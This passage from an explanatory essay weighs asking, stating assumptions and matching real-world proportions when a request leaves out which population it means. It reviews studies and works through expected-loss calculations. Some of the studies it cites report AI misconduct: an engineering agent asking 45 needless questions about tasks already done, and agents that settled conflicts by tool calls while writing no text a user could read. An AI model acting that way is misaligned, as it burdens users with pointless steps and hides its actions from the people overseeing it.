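Entropy is zero if all ten replies agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. The probabilities in the nurse example (0.54, 0.40 and 0.06) give an entropy of about 1.25 bits.

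Simulating users can only reveal populations that the model generates. If all ten simulated users mean the United States, the entropy is zero and the model answers without asking, however many real users mean somewhere else. Even if the model simulates users in the same proportions as real ones, a country that 6% of users mean will be missing by chance from ten replies about 54% of the time.

Zhang and Choi tested the method on answering factual questions, translating English sentences into French, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, which are now old. The baselines were the probability the model gave its own answer, the model's judgement of whether it needed a follow-up question, and the entropy of several sampled answers. To keep bad questions from affecting the results, they gave GPT-3.5 the possible meanings and had it write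 the questions and replies.

Each method's score is how often it ranked a request that clarification would help above one that it wouldn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. INTENT-SIM had the best score in four of the six combinations of task and model, and in three of those its lead over every baseline was statistically significant. But its scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, at best a modest improvement on chance. On factual questions with GPT-3, clarifying the 30% of requests that INTENT-SIM ranked highest brought 49% of the benefit of clarifying all of them. Ranking requests by the entropy of the sampled answers did equally well there.

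Asking helped more with unusual meanings. Clarifying every factual question raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8% when the test reflected what people most often meant, and from 22.7% to 40.8% when each possible meaning counted equally. This supports the argument that asking most helps people whose meaning a model tends to guess wrong.

### What later methods added

Entropy doesn't distinguish the nurse with a job offer from the person settling an argument. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, accounted for the stakes by having a model estimate how much each question would improve its final decision, then subtract a penalty for asking. They tested this on flight choices, online shopping and a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even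 though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. It did worse when the penalty was very high. At the highest penalty in one set of tests, it lost 0.96 points on average, while a model that never asked scored zero.

Users can often correct a wrong answer, which makes guessing less risky. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when calculating whether a question was worth asking. When simulated users could correct the model, their method asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections was also lower. In a separate test on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

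Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort. The extra effort apparently went into improving the answer instead of checking what the user meant. In *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), Su and Cardie found that models often call a question ambiguous when asked about it, yet answer it without comment in normal use. Training can change this to some extent. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues report that a model they trained to ask informative questions completed slightly more tasks.

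Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, estimated uncertainty with less computation. One of their examples, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", depends on whether the user means American, Canadian or Australian dollars. Their method lists the possible meanings, merges duplicates and can weight each meaning by its plausibility, without answering the question. It detected ambiguity slightly better than methods that compare answers (0.633 against 0.609 on the same type of scale as Zhang and Choi's) and generated between 4 and 26 times less text. They tested whether a request was ambiguous, whereas Zhang and Choi tested whether asking a clarifying question would help. Their method would flag a question about the drinking age that could refer to France, Spain or Australia, although the answer is the same for all three. They defend counting such cases because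 the difference may matter later in the conversation, for instance if the user then asks about the fine for serving a minor.

### Which questions users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied what is worth asking about in software engineering, where automated tests show whether a model has fixed a bug. When they removed different kinds of information from bug reports, a coding model's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated the importance of each kind of information with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding that kind to different combinations of the others.

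Details of the error, such as an error message, mattered most, followed by guidance on how to write the fix. Software versions and settings were missing from only 3% of the vague reports in the sample but were fairly important when absent. This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. The paper also gives conflicting figures for whether error details or the expected behaviour are missing most often, which weakens its broader claim that the most common gaps are not the most important ones.

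Vijayvargiya and colleagues also examined which questions users could answer, counting a question as answerable if the information was in the full bug report but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to request something specific that the user could see or do, such as "Which Python version?" rather than "What is the optimal version?" Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. Success levelled off as the number of questions grew. A small model that the researchers trained to ask important, answerable questions solved 36.8% of tasks with three questions on average, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5 with about five. Without any questions, the coding model solved 22.4%.

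The simulated user in this study knew only what was in the full report, and no test suite can check whether a salary comparison used the right group. The study's ranking of information won't carry over to populations, but its distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions probably will. People don't think to mention their country, just as they don't think to mention a software version, but they can supply either immediately when asked. "Which comparison group should I use?" is more like asking which version is optimal. A user who wonders whether their salary is good may not know which group to choose, but could more easily answer "Are you about to negotiate a raise?"

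Asking the user which population they mean is a problem when they need help working that out. Suppose someone who lives in Portugal and works remotely for a German company asks how much notice they must give. If the model asks which country's law applies, it leaves the difficult part to the user. It would do better to ask where they work and what their contract says, then work out which law applies.

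### How people react to being asked

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) studied people with real questions about their own health. They interviewed 33 participants who were using chatbots. Participants valued questions that drew out details they might not have thought to share, even if this delayed the answer by several turns. In a further study, 130 people each used two chatbots in random order without knowing which was which. They rated the one designed to seek context as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them than the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash.

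The preferred chatbot also displayed its best answer so far beside the questions, so users didn't have to wait for one, which may explain part of the preference. The participants were also discussing their own health and had agreed to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot. Someone who only wants to know the drinking age may be less patient with follow-up questions.

A larger study, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a drawback. It gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made a recommendation, and the other half received a recommendation immediately. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that would arrive after the installation deadline.

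People who had answered questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt that the assistant understood them better. Only 17% agreed that answering was an effort. But people who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, while the other group spent 81. They accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group, and 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part that a question had covered and 43% when it was elsewhere.

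Zheng and colleagues can't tell how much of this came from the questions, because the recommendations also followed the preferences people had just given. In normal use, a model that asks a question will usually use the answer anyway. A user who replies "India" and then sees a figure for senior nurses in private hospitals in Delhi may be less likely to notice that it doesn't apply to them. The question only settled the country, but the user may feel that it also settled the kind of nurse.

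### When asking costs too much

How much a question burdens the user depends on when it comes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) consider one person who oversees several AI agents and is only sometimes available. They treat the interruption, the time needed to answer and the delay as separate drawbacks of asking. An agent ordering equipment might need to know which country's safety standard applies. It can search old orders, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the country.

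Searching saves the manager's time, but each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old orders mention the country, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The first search then has a 25% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with plenty of other work can have more reason to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the manager's reply. In their simulations, a policy that accounted for how the agents' questions delayed one another cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

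If the user gives a useful reply with probability *r*, and the model otherwise falls back on its guess, the rule becomes *r*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. For the nurse with the job offer, asking is worthwhile only if *r* is above about 0.43. Most people can name a country, so that condition is easy to meet in a chat. In an automated pipeline that requests 5,000 invented patients overnight, *r* is zero and a question may break the program. The developer could instead answer once for all 5,000 patients when setting up the pipeline.

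The rule also fails to prevent skewed results across composition requests. If thirty users each want one fictional chief executive, hardly any would consider a man or a woman a wrong answer. *L* is close to zero for each user, so under the rule the model should never ask, and it may still invent thirty men. Asking works better when one person requests all thirty, because they can name a country or the proportions they want. Even then, many users will have no preference and will leave the choice to the model.

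Questions about age, sex or citizenship burden the user more because they are personal. Dong and colleagues warn that a model trying to reduce its uncertainty may collect sensitive information, and they recommend collecting as little as possible and letting users decline. For a visa, the model need only ask which passport the user will travel on, not where they were born. If the burden of a personal question is 5 instead of 2, the nurse-pay calculation favors guessing even at the higher stakes, because the harm from guessing is only 4.6.

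It also matters which users the model asks. Asking every user in Leeds which country's pay they mean is a minor nuisance, but asking only users with names like Priya singles them out as probable foreigners, much as a reply in rupees would.

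## The case for answering and stating the assumption

A clarifying question takes up the time of every user who gets one, including those whose country the model would have guessed correctly. Suppose users ask what nurses earn, and the model begins its reply "Nurses in India typically earn". Users who meant India get their answer at once, and only those who meant another country, such as the UK, have to correct the assumption, which they can see in the reply.

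Stating the assumption can help even if the user doesn't reply. Someone who didn't know that the drinking age varies by country can learn this from "21 in the United States". If they forward the answer to a friend in Canada, the friend can see that it may not apply there. A model that writes "in the UK" for everyone in Leeds also treats a user named Priya the same way as her neighbours.

### Three forms of stated assumption

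Suppose a user asks how much to tip in a restaurant. A model could name one population: "In the United States, 15% to 20% is usual." It could give a conditional answer for several: "15% to 20% in the United States, about 10% in Britain if the bill doesn't include service, and nothing in Japan." Or it could give a generic answer: "Customs differ between countries, so check whether the bill includes service and ask someone local."

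Answering for one population and stating that assumption works best when that population is much likelier than the others, or when each answer is long. An American who asks about unfair dismissal wants a page on American law, not five pages on five countries. The drawback is that the answer is wrong for everyone else, and they have to notice the stated assumption to realize this.

A conditional answer relies less on the user noticing a stated assumption. An answer that gives nurses' pay in both India and the UK leaves out only 6% of the users with British spelling. Conditional answers also help people who don't know which group they want. Someone who asks whether their salary is good will understand their position when they see it compared with salaries in the whole country and in their own occupation. Conditional answers become unwieldy when twenty countries are plausible.

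The generic reply about tipping isn't wrong for anyone, but the user still doesn't know how much to leave. It assumes no population and only points out that the request didn't specify one. That is enough when the user needs something that is true everywhere, such as the difference between gross and net pay. When the user needs a number, they still have to find it themselves, whereas a clarifying question would at least have led to an answer.

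All three forms suit single-answer requests better than composition requests. A model that writes thirty chief executives for one user can add that it based the mix on large listed companies in the United States, and the user can object if they wanted small German firms. If thirty users each get one executive, none of them can check the mix against that statement, because each sees only one character.

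### How many users have to notice

Let *n* be the share of users with a wrong answer who notice the assumption and correct it, and *k* the burden of correcting it. As before, *p* is the probability of a right guess, *L* the harm of a wrong answer and *c* the nuisance of a question. Stating the assumption is better than asking when

(1 − *p*)[*nk* + (1 − *n*)*L*] < *c*

For the user with British spelling, the best guess is India, and it is wrong 46% of the time. Suppose a question and a correction each carry a loss of 2, and a wrong answer that the user doesn't notice carries a loss of 10. If 80% of users given a wrong answer notice, the expected loss from answering and stating the assumption is 0.46 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10), or about 1.7, which is less than the loss from asking. If only half notice, it is about 2.8, and asking is better. The two policies break even when about 71% notice.

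The share of users who have to notice a wrong assumption falls as the model's guesses improve. If the model guesses right 70% of the time, 42% of affected users have to notice. At 80%, stating the assumption is no worse than asking, even if nobody notices. With three equally likely readings, as there might be for a question about the Giants, 88% would have to notice. If everyone noticed, stating the assumption would always be better than asking, because correcting the model is assumed to be as much trouble as answering its question, and fewer people have to do it.

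With the same numbers, the conditional answer has an expected loss of about 0.4, even if only half of the 6% of people it leaves out notice the omission. It is therefore better than asking unless reading the second country's figure adds a burden of more than about 1.6.

A developer can also reduce *k*. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) distinguishes guided corrections, which offer specific alternatives, from freeform ones, which require more of the user. "Or did you mean the UK?" at the end of a reply is a guided correction that the user can answer with one word. The standards also warn designers never to rely on corrections to make up for poor results. For long answers, *k* can be large, because someone who reads eight pages before realising that they cover the wrong country loses much more time than a question would have taken. If *k* is 6, the loss from stating the assumption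 is about 3.1, even when 80% of users notice it. A long report should therefore name its population at the top, or the model should ask before writing it.

### Whether users notice

There is little direct evidence on how often people notice that an answer names the wrong population. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which some recommendations broke a requirement of the task. At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants who had received recommendations without any clarifying questions said they had noticed 50% of the faults, compared with 40% for those who had answered questions, but this difference could be due to chance.

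Participants who noticed a fault accepted the faulty part 24% of the time, compared with 92% for those who didn't notice. Those with only a vague suspicion still accepted it 90% of the time. Without clarifying questions, participants wrote a request that correctly named the fault for 38% of the faulty recommendations. If users corrected wrong assumptions about the country at that rate, the loss from stating the assumption in the nurse-pay example would be about 3.2, and asking would be clearly better.

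The real rate for countries could well be higher. Participants had to find faults in recommendations of about 200 words by comparing them with a list of someone else's requirements. A user who meant the UK already knows that, and "in India" at the start of a reply is hard to miss. But the researchers had told participants to check each recommendation against the list, which stayed on the screen, and few people read a chatbot's answer that carefully at home.

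*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that prominence matters. In the study, 90 people rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were false, and two of those concerned the wrong population. One gave a figure for visitors aged 45 to 70 that the system had calculated for visitors of all ages. People who saw only the statements gave the false ones an average rating of 1.63. The average was 0.03 among people who also saw the computer code, in which a careful reader could find the missing age filter, and −2.17 among people who saw the steps of the analysis in plain form with the mismatch in red.

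The red highlighting required advance information that the statement was false. A model that has guessed India can't identify the users who meant the UK, so it can't highlight the mistake only for them. But it can name the country in the first sentence, which is better than making the reader work it out from a currency sign, because that is closer to hiding it in the code.

People can remember a short notice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbots that try to persuade, in which 79% of the participants who saw a notice about the chatbot's intent before the chat remembered it at the end. That is close to the 80% in the favourable calculation. But recall questions overstate how many people remember a notice, since 30% of the participants who had seen no label reported seeing one that identified the chatbot as an AI.

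People who notice a problem don't always act on it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), some participants who doubted a deliberately bad chatbot followed its security advice anyway, and one left a device unencrypted. The way a model presents its assumptions may affect whether people correct them. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested assistants that listed their assumptions. One participant was more critical of the list when it was editable, and otherwise would "just go with it". This is only one person's comment, but it suggests that a "Country: India" box with a menu might prompt more corrections than the same words in a paragraph.

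### What happened when research agents stated assumptions

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) present UNDERSPEC-DR, a framework for studying research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out of their questions, they collected the logs of three junior researchers who used the agent DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks. When an answer was unsatisfactory, the junior researchers rewrote the question until they were happy with the result.

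Wen and colleagues obtained 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question added information missing from the first. The most common omission was scope (the time, place, population or field a question is about), which 45% of those 176 first questions lacked. Precise terms were missing from 37% and preferences about the answer from 33%. Wen and colleagues don't separate population from the rest of scope. Their pairs also come only from questions that failed the first time, so the 45% doesn't apply to questions in general.

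They then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three benchmarks: ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench. DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered both the complete and the shortened questions. An AI judge scored each answer on how well it met the needs stated in the complete question. Removing the scope lowered scores significantly in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu averaged 0.79 on complete questions and 0.62 on those without their scope. The citations supported the answers about as well as before, so a reader checking them would have found little wrong.

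One question was about using the inhaled drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But when the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, the answer still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score.

Wen and colleagues sorted the responses into three categories. In Ask, the agent asked for clarification instead of answering. In Assume, it recognised that something was missing, stated an assumption and went on. In Unaware, it answered as if the question were complete. When only the scope was missing, Unaware was the most common response for every agent on every benchmark, at 57% to 97% of runs, while Assume made up 3% to 43%. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 1.7% of runs on ResearchQA, and no agent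 asked in the other eight combinations of agent and benchmark.

The four conditions were missing scope, missing terms, missing preferences, and all three together. In three of them, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps an agent notices may be the ones that leave the most doubt, while it may miss others because they are small and the intended meaning is easy to guess. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that stating assumptions does harm.

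A made-up example shows how this could happen even if stating an assumption helps. Suppose 80 of 100 questions have mild gaps that lower the score by 0.10, and the other 20 have severe gaps that lower it by 0.40. Stating an assumption reduces either loss by 0.05. The agent states one for 16 of the severe questions and 4 of the mild ones. Its average loss is then 0.29 when it states an assumption and 0.115 when it doesn't, even though every stated assumption improved the answer.

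The comparison also pools agents and benchmarks with different rates of stated assumptions, which were much more common on DeepResearch Bench than on the other two. Because no user replied and the judge scored only the first answer, the experiment counts the harm of a wrong guess but omits the main benefit of stating it, which is that the user can correct it. For example, if an agent writes that it takes the question to be about patients who cough up blood, a surgeon can correct it in ten seconds. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to have the same agent answer the same questions with and without the statement, and let users respond.

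The result fits the calculation of whether to ask. If the gaps that agents recognise are mostly those that leave them unsure, then *p* is low in those cases, and asking is more likely to be worthwhile. But the agents in this study almost always carried on without asking.

### A rule that accepts a prominent statement

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) built stated assumptions into a grading rule in *WILDSEEK*. They collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots in English, most on sensitive subjects such as health, money and law. They graded answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on several criteria, including whether the model treated the United States as the default.

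The grader first checks the question for an explicit sign of a country, such as a mention of Medicare or the NHS. If there is none, it checks the answer for American institutions, dollar amounts or legal rules presented as if they applied everywhere. An answer that contains them fails unless it "explicitly and prominently" acknowledges that the information is specific to the United States, or prompts the user to check local rules.

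When someone asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, the model listed the Internal Revenue Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and the federal jobs website. Most readers could tell these are American, but the answer failed because it never made clear that it covered only one country. Starting with "In the United States" would have been enough to pass.

Without web search, 9.1% of answers failed this criterion, compared with 13.1% with search. Gemini's failure rate fell from about 14% to 9% when it could search, while Claude's rose from about 10% to 21%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate without search, at 3% to 5% depending on the type of question, and its rate rose to 8% to 10% with search. These percentages include many questions for which the country doesn't matter, such as which foods are high in protein, so the failure rate among questions that depend on a country must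 be higher. Ceron and colleagues don't report how many answers passed because they named the United States and how many passed because they contained nothing American.

People found the rule hard to apply. Two annotators who graded a sample had an agreement score of 0.28 on this criterion, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussion raised the score to only 0.40, the lowest of any criterion. Annotators may differ on how prominent a statement has to be, and on whether a website everyone knows is American needs a label.

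### Clutter and stock caveats

An answer about nurses' pay rests on many assumptions besides the country. It may assume a particular year, a registered nurse, full-time work, no overtime and pay before tax. A model that listed them all would make the important one harder to find. The expected-loss calculation can help to choose which to state. Naming India lowers the expected loss from the guess from 4.6 to about 1.7 if 80% of the affected users notice. If the model is 98% sure that the user wants pay before tax, and the loss from a mistake about this would be 3, then stating it can reduce the expected loss by at most 0.06. That is worth doing only if it takes a few words, as in "₹30,000 a month before tax", rather than a separate sentence.

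Stock caveats are an easy way to seem careful. "Laws vary by location" could pass the WILDSEEK rule because it prompts the user to check. But a user who reads "The drinking age is 21. Laws vary by location" still can't tell where the drinking age is 21. "21 in the United States" is shorter and lets the user notice if the model assumed the wrong country.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 adults in the United States. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to check the results. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. Such self-reports probably overstate how much people catch. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 143 of 180 participants said they always or often checked details themselves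 when they used AI, but participants noticed at most half of the faults. Making a stock caveat more prominent may not help much either, although the evidence is thin. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, found no significant effect of a disclaimer's placement.

### Assumptions about the wrong variable

A model can state a correct assumption and still leave out the one that matters. If it replies "Assuming you work full time, this is a good salary for your country", an engineer who wanted a comparison with other engineers has nothing to correct, because they do work full time and live in that country. The statement may also reassure them that the model has considered the alternatives. Clarifying questions seem to have a similar effect. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who had answered such questions named the fault in 23% of cases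 when it was in a part that a question had covered, and in 37% when it was elsewhere.

Models have difficulty identifying the important gaps in a request. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) had an agent ask a fixed number of questions before turning a request into a database query. When it asked two questions, most were about real ambiguities, but when it asked ten, only about half were. The rest concerned minor details or things the user couldn't answer. A model that has to list its assumptions would probably also run out of important ones and start listing trivial ones.

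Sometimes a model leaves out the crucial assumption. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), models wrote programs to predict risks, for example in child welfare, from the records of people who had received no intervention. Such predictions apply to everyone else only if people with the same recorded characteristics face similar underlying risks whether or not anyone intervened. An earlier set of models stated this kind of assumption in 2.4% of suitable answers, and a newer set in 21.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 stated one in 29 of 30 answers about child welfare, so the best models can do this reliably on at least some tasks.

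A model could combine the policies by stating minor assumptions and asking about serious ones. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an engineering agent that labelled the values it had assumed. When it could ask about anything, it asked the user 45 questions about tasks that were already complete. Limiting it to questions about the labelled values stopped this, but it then got three tasks wrong that it had previously got right, because it didn't ask about some of the values it had labelled.

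### When the model acts instead of answering

A wrong figure for nurses' pay does no harm until someone uses it, so there is time to correct it, but there may be no such time when an agent books, pays for or deletes something. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an OpenAI rule that allows a model to state its assumptions but warns about mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as texting a user's ex instead of their spouse. Assuming the wrong population can also be hard to reverse, for example if an agent files a tax form under the wrong country's rules and only then mentions which country it assumed.

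Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that in such cases an agent may act only if, for each claim the action depends on, the agent has checked it, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. Stating the assumption is therefore enough if the agent has only drafted the tax form, but not if it has already submitted it.

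Disclosure also requires the model to write something the user can read. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested older open models on tasks where two of their sources of guidance conflicted. In 887 runs, the model settled the conflict by calling a tool (sending a command to other software). In 876 of those runs it wrote no text, so the user had no statement to read.

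## The case for matching real-world proportions

If thirty users each ask for one fictional chief executive, a model following any of the other three policies can infer the right country, ask about it or name it in every reply, and still invent thirty men. A model that matched real-world proportions would vary its characters so that, over many replies, their mix resembled that of an actual group. Women hold about a third of chief executive jobs in the United States, so about ten of the thirty characters would be women.

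When the mix of characters matches real-world proportions, someone who reads all thirty business-school cases in a set will get roughly the right idea of who runs American companies. Anyone can check the mix by counting the characters and comparing the count with official statistics. The developer also doesn't have to decide what share of chief executives should be women, a question on which its customers disagree.

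Comparing a model's output with published figures can also reveal errors that a rule such as "show more women" would miss. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared the American workforce with over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations, written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Averaged over models and occupations, the share of Black workers was 9 percentage points too low and the share of Hispanic workers 17 points too high.

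### Why it does not suit single-answer requests

Suppose 70% of the people who ask about the drinking age mean one country and 30% mean another with a different age, and the model can't tell them apart. If it always answers for the likelier country, it is right 70% of the time. If it answers in proportion, it picks the first country 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, and it picks the second 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those. It is therefore right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

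The same holds for any number of countries. A model that chooses each country in proportion to its probability *pᵢ* is right with probability Σ *pᵢ*². This is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the earlier example of nurses' pay, where the probabilities are 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06, a model that always answers for India is right 54% of the time, compared with 46% for one that answers in proportion.

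Answering in proportion spreads the errors more evenly. In the drinking-age example, users who mean the second country get the right answer 30% of the time instead of never. But accuracy for the larger group falls from 100% to 70%, and nobody can rely on the reply, because the same question might get "18" one time and "21" the next. An answer that gives both ages and says which country each applies to is right for both groups.

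For composition requests, by contrast, matching real-world proportions works better than always choosing the likelier character. If 70% of a real group are men, a model that always chooses the likelier character will write only men, overstating their share by 30 percentage points. If it chooses men 70% of the time, the mix will be right on average. In practice, models often write only one kind of character. Van der Linden and colleagues found that in the typical occupation, all of DeepSeek's profiles had the same gender, as did all of Mistral's.

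### The reference class problem

To match real-world proportions, a model must first choose which real group to match. Philosophers call the difficulty of this choice the reference class problem, and the English logician John Venn discussed it in 1866. For example, a 50-year-old smoker in Leeds belongs to the classes of 50-year-olds, smokers and people in Leeds, and each class has its own death rate. An insurer who wants to know the smoker's chance of reaching 80 has to choose which class to use.

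The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule helps in some cases, but the insurer may have good figures for smokers and for Leeds and none for smokers in Leeds. The rule then doesn't settle which of the two to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2023) describes a deeper difficulty in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*. He writes that, intuitively, all the relevant evidence determines the right class, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant without appealing to probabilities. The insurer would then need probabilities to choose the class it wanted to use to find a probability.

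"Match reality" doesn't specify a single number, because an American chief executive is also a manager, a worker and a US resident, and the share of women differs between these groups.

Reichenbach's rule is easy to apply to invented people, but it does not justify using one group's proportions for them. An invented chief executive has only the traits that the user supplied, whereas an insurer can always look for more facts about a real smoker. The narrowest class that fits "a chief executive in the United States" is therefore actual American chief executives. But the rule is for estimating something about a real case, and there is no fact about an invented executive's sex to estimate. The reason for preferring one group's proportions has to come from what the characters are for.

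### Four standards for one prompt

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) start from that point in *Who Should Be Generated?* They prompted six models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 4 Maverick) 30 times each to create a chief executive in the United States. Women made up 77% to 100% of the characters, depending on the model. In reality, women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of residents. Equal shares for each category would set the target at 50.0%, and someone could also hold that no target applies.

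All six models wrote too many women by any of the three figures, so the choice of figure here affects only the size of the excess. But a model that wrote 42% women would have 9 points too many compared with chief executives and about 8 too few compared with residents.

Zheng, He and colleagues distinguish a comparator, any distribution used to measure outputs, from a target, a comparator adopted as the standard the outputs ought to meet. Accurate statistics provide only a comparator. To turn one into a target, they argue, an evaluator has to make four commitments.

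The evaluator first states what they are assessing, for what use, and what counts as one output. Zheng, He and colleagues assess how a model divides the chance of appearing in a role, such as doctor or cleaner, among different kinds of people. The use is ordinary writing about a present-day place, and each main character counts as one output.

The evaluator has to decide whose representation counts and defend that choice. This means naming a population and the condition for belonging to it, such as living in a country or holding a job. The evaluator also has to decide how much weight each member gets, then choose a data source and a list of categories to turn those weights into numbers. An evaluator who can't defend one of these choices has no target to match and should say so instead of using whichever table is available.

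### Residents or job-holders

A prompt for a chief executive in the United States includes a place and a job, and statistics exist for both. Zheng, He and colleagues use the statistics for the place because they take the place to identify the public that the writing depicts, while the job only limits what the character does for a living. If a kind of person lives in the country but never appears as a chief executive, that absence needs a justification.

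Zheng, He and colleagues argue against using workforce figures by default to choose an invented character's group. Those figures show who got the job after differences in schooling, training, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and you can't tell from the total which of these causes should affect an invented character. A character can also do the work convincingly without belonging to the group that usually does it. They would use workforce figures only if someone stated and defended the aim of reproducing the workforce.

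The target is therefore the same for every job. About half of the American nurses, engineers and cleaners a model portrays would be women, although most real nurses are women and most real engineers are men.

The argument shows that workforce figures need a purpose before they can serve as a target, but so do resident figures, as Zheng, He and colleagues acknowledge. They adopt the premise that including residents matters and say that the words "in the United States" don't entail it. They also list other groups that could count for other uses, including citizens, the intended audience, speakers of a language and the people who use the product. An evaluator who rejects their premise about residents therefore has no reason to accept their 49.8% target.

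Resident shares also can't apply to every trait. About a fifth of American residents are under 18, so matching resident shares by age would make about a fifth of a model's chief executives children. Zheng, He and colleagues apply resident shares only to gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, arguing that nothing about the job justifies treating people differently by these traits. For age or education, someone has to decide which differences the job justifies. A defender of workforce figures might propose a compromise, such as matching the mix of people qualified to be chief executives, but Zheng, He and colleagues say this would need its own justification.

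Another objection is that equal proportions may mislead readers. If half the executives in a set of business-school cases are women, a student may overestimate women's share of executive jobs by about 17 points. A developer who cares mainly about what readers will believe has a reason to prefer the workforce figure, even though nobody asked for a simulation.

### Counting people or counting categories

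Even after choosing residents, an evaluator has to divide the characters among them. Zheng, He and colleagues give every resident equal weight because nobody has defended a reason to weight them differently. The target for a category is then its share of the population:

*P*\*(*a*) = residents in category *a* / all residents

The alternative is to give each category equal weight, which barely changes the result for gender (49.8% against 50.0%) but changes it a lot for religion. The table shows how 800 invented residents of England and Wales would divide under each rule, based on the 2021 census shares that Zheng, He and colleagues used.

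| Religion | Equal weight per person | Equal weight per category |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 393 | 100 |
| No religion | 317 | 100 |
| Muslim | 55 | 100 |
| Hindu | 15 | 100 |
| Sikh | 8 | 100 |
| Other religion | 5 | 100 |
| Buddhist | 4 | 100 |
| Jewish | 4 | 100 |

If every category gets equal weight, each Jewish resident counts about 100 times as much as each Christian one. The result also depends on how the statistics office draws its categories. If it split Christians into Anglicans, Catholics and other Christians, there would be ten categories instead of eight, and the Christian share of the characters would rise from 12.5% to 30% without any change in the population. If every person gets equal weight, splitting a category doesn't change its total share.

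### How AP-Bench measures the distance

Zheng, He and colleagues built AP-Bench, a benchmark that measures how far models are from the resident-based target. It covers 12 countries or regions and six jobs: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner. The models wrote short stories and character descriptions. Half the prompts left out demographic traits. In the other half, the researchers told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but didn't specify what these should be. The six models each produced 30 outputs per combination, or 51,840 in total.

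The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. If *q* is the model's mix, *P* is the target and *M* is halfway between them, then

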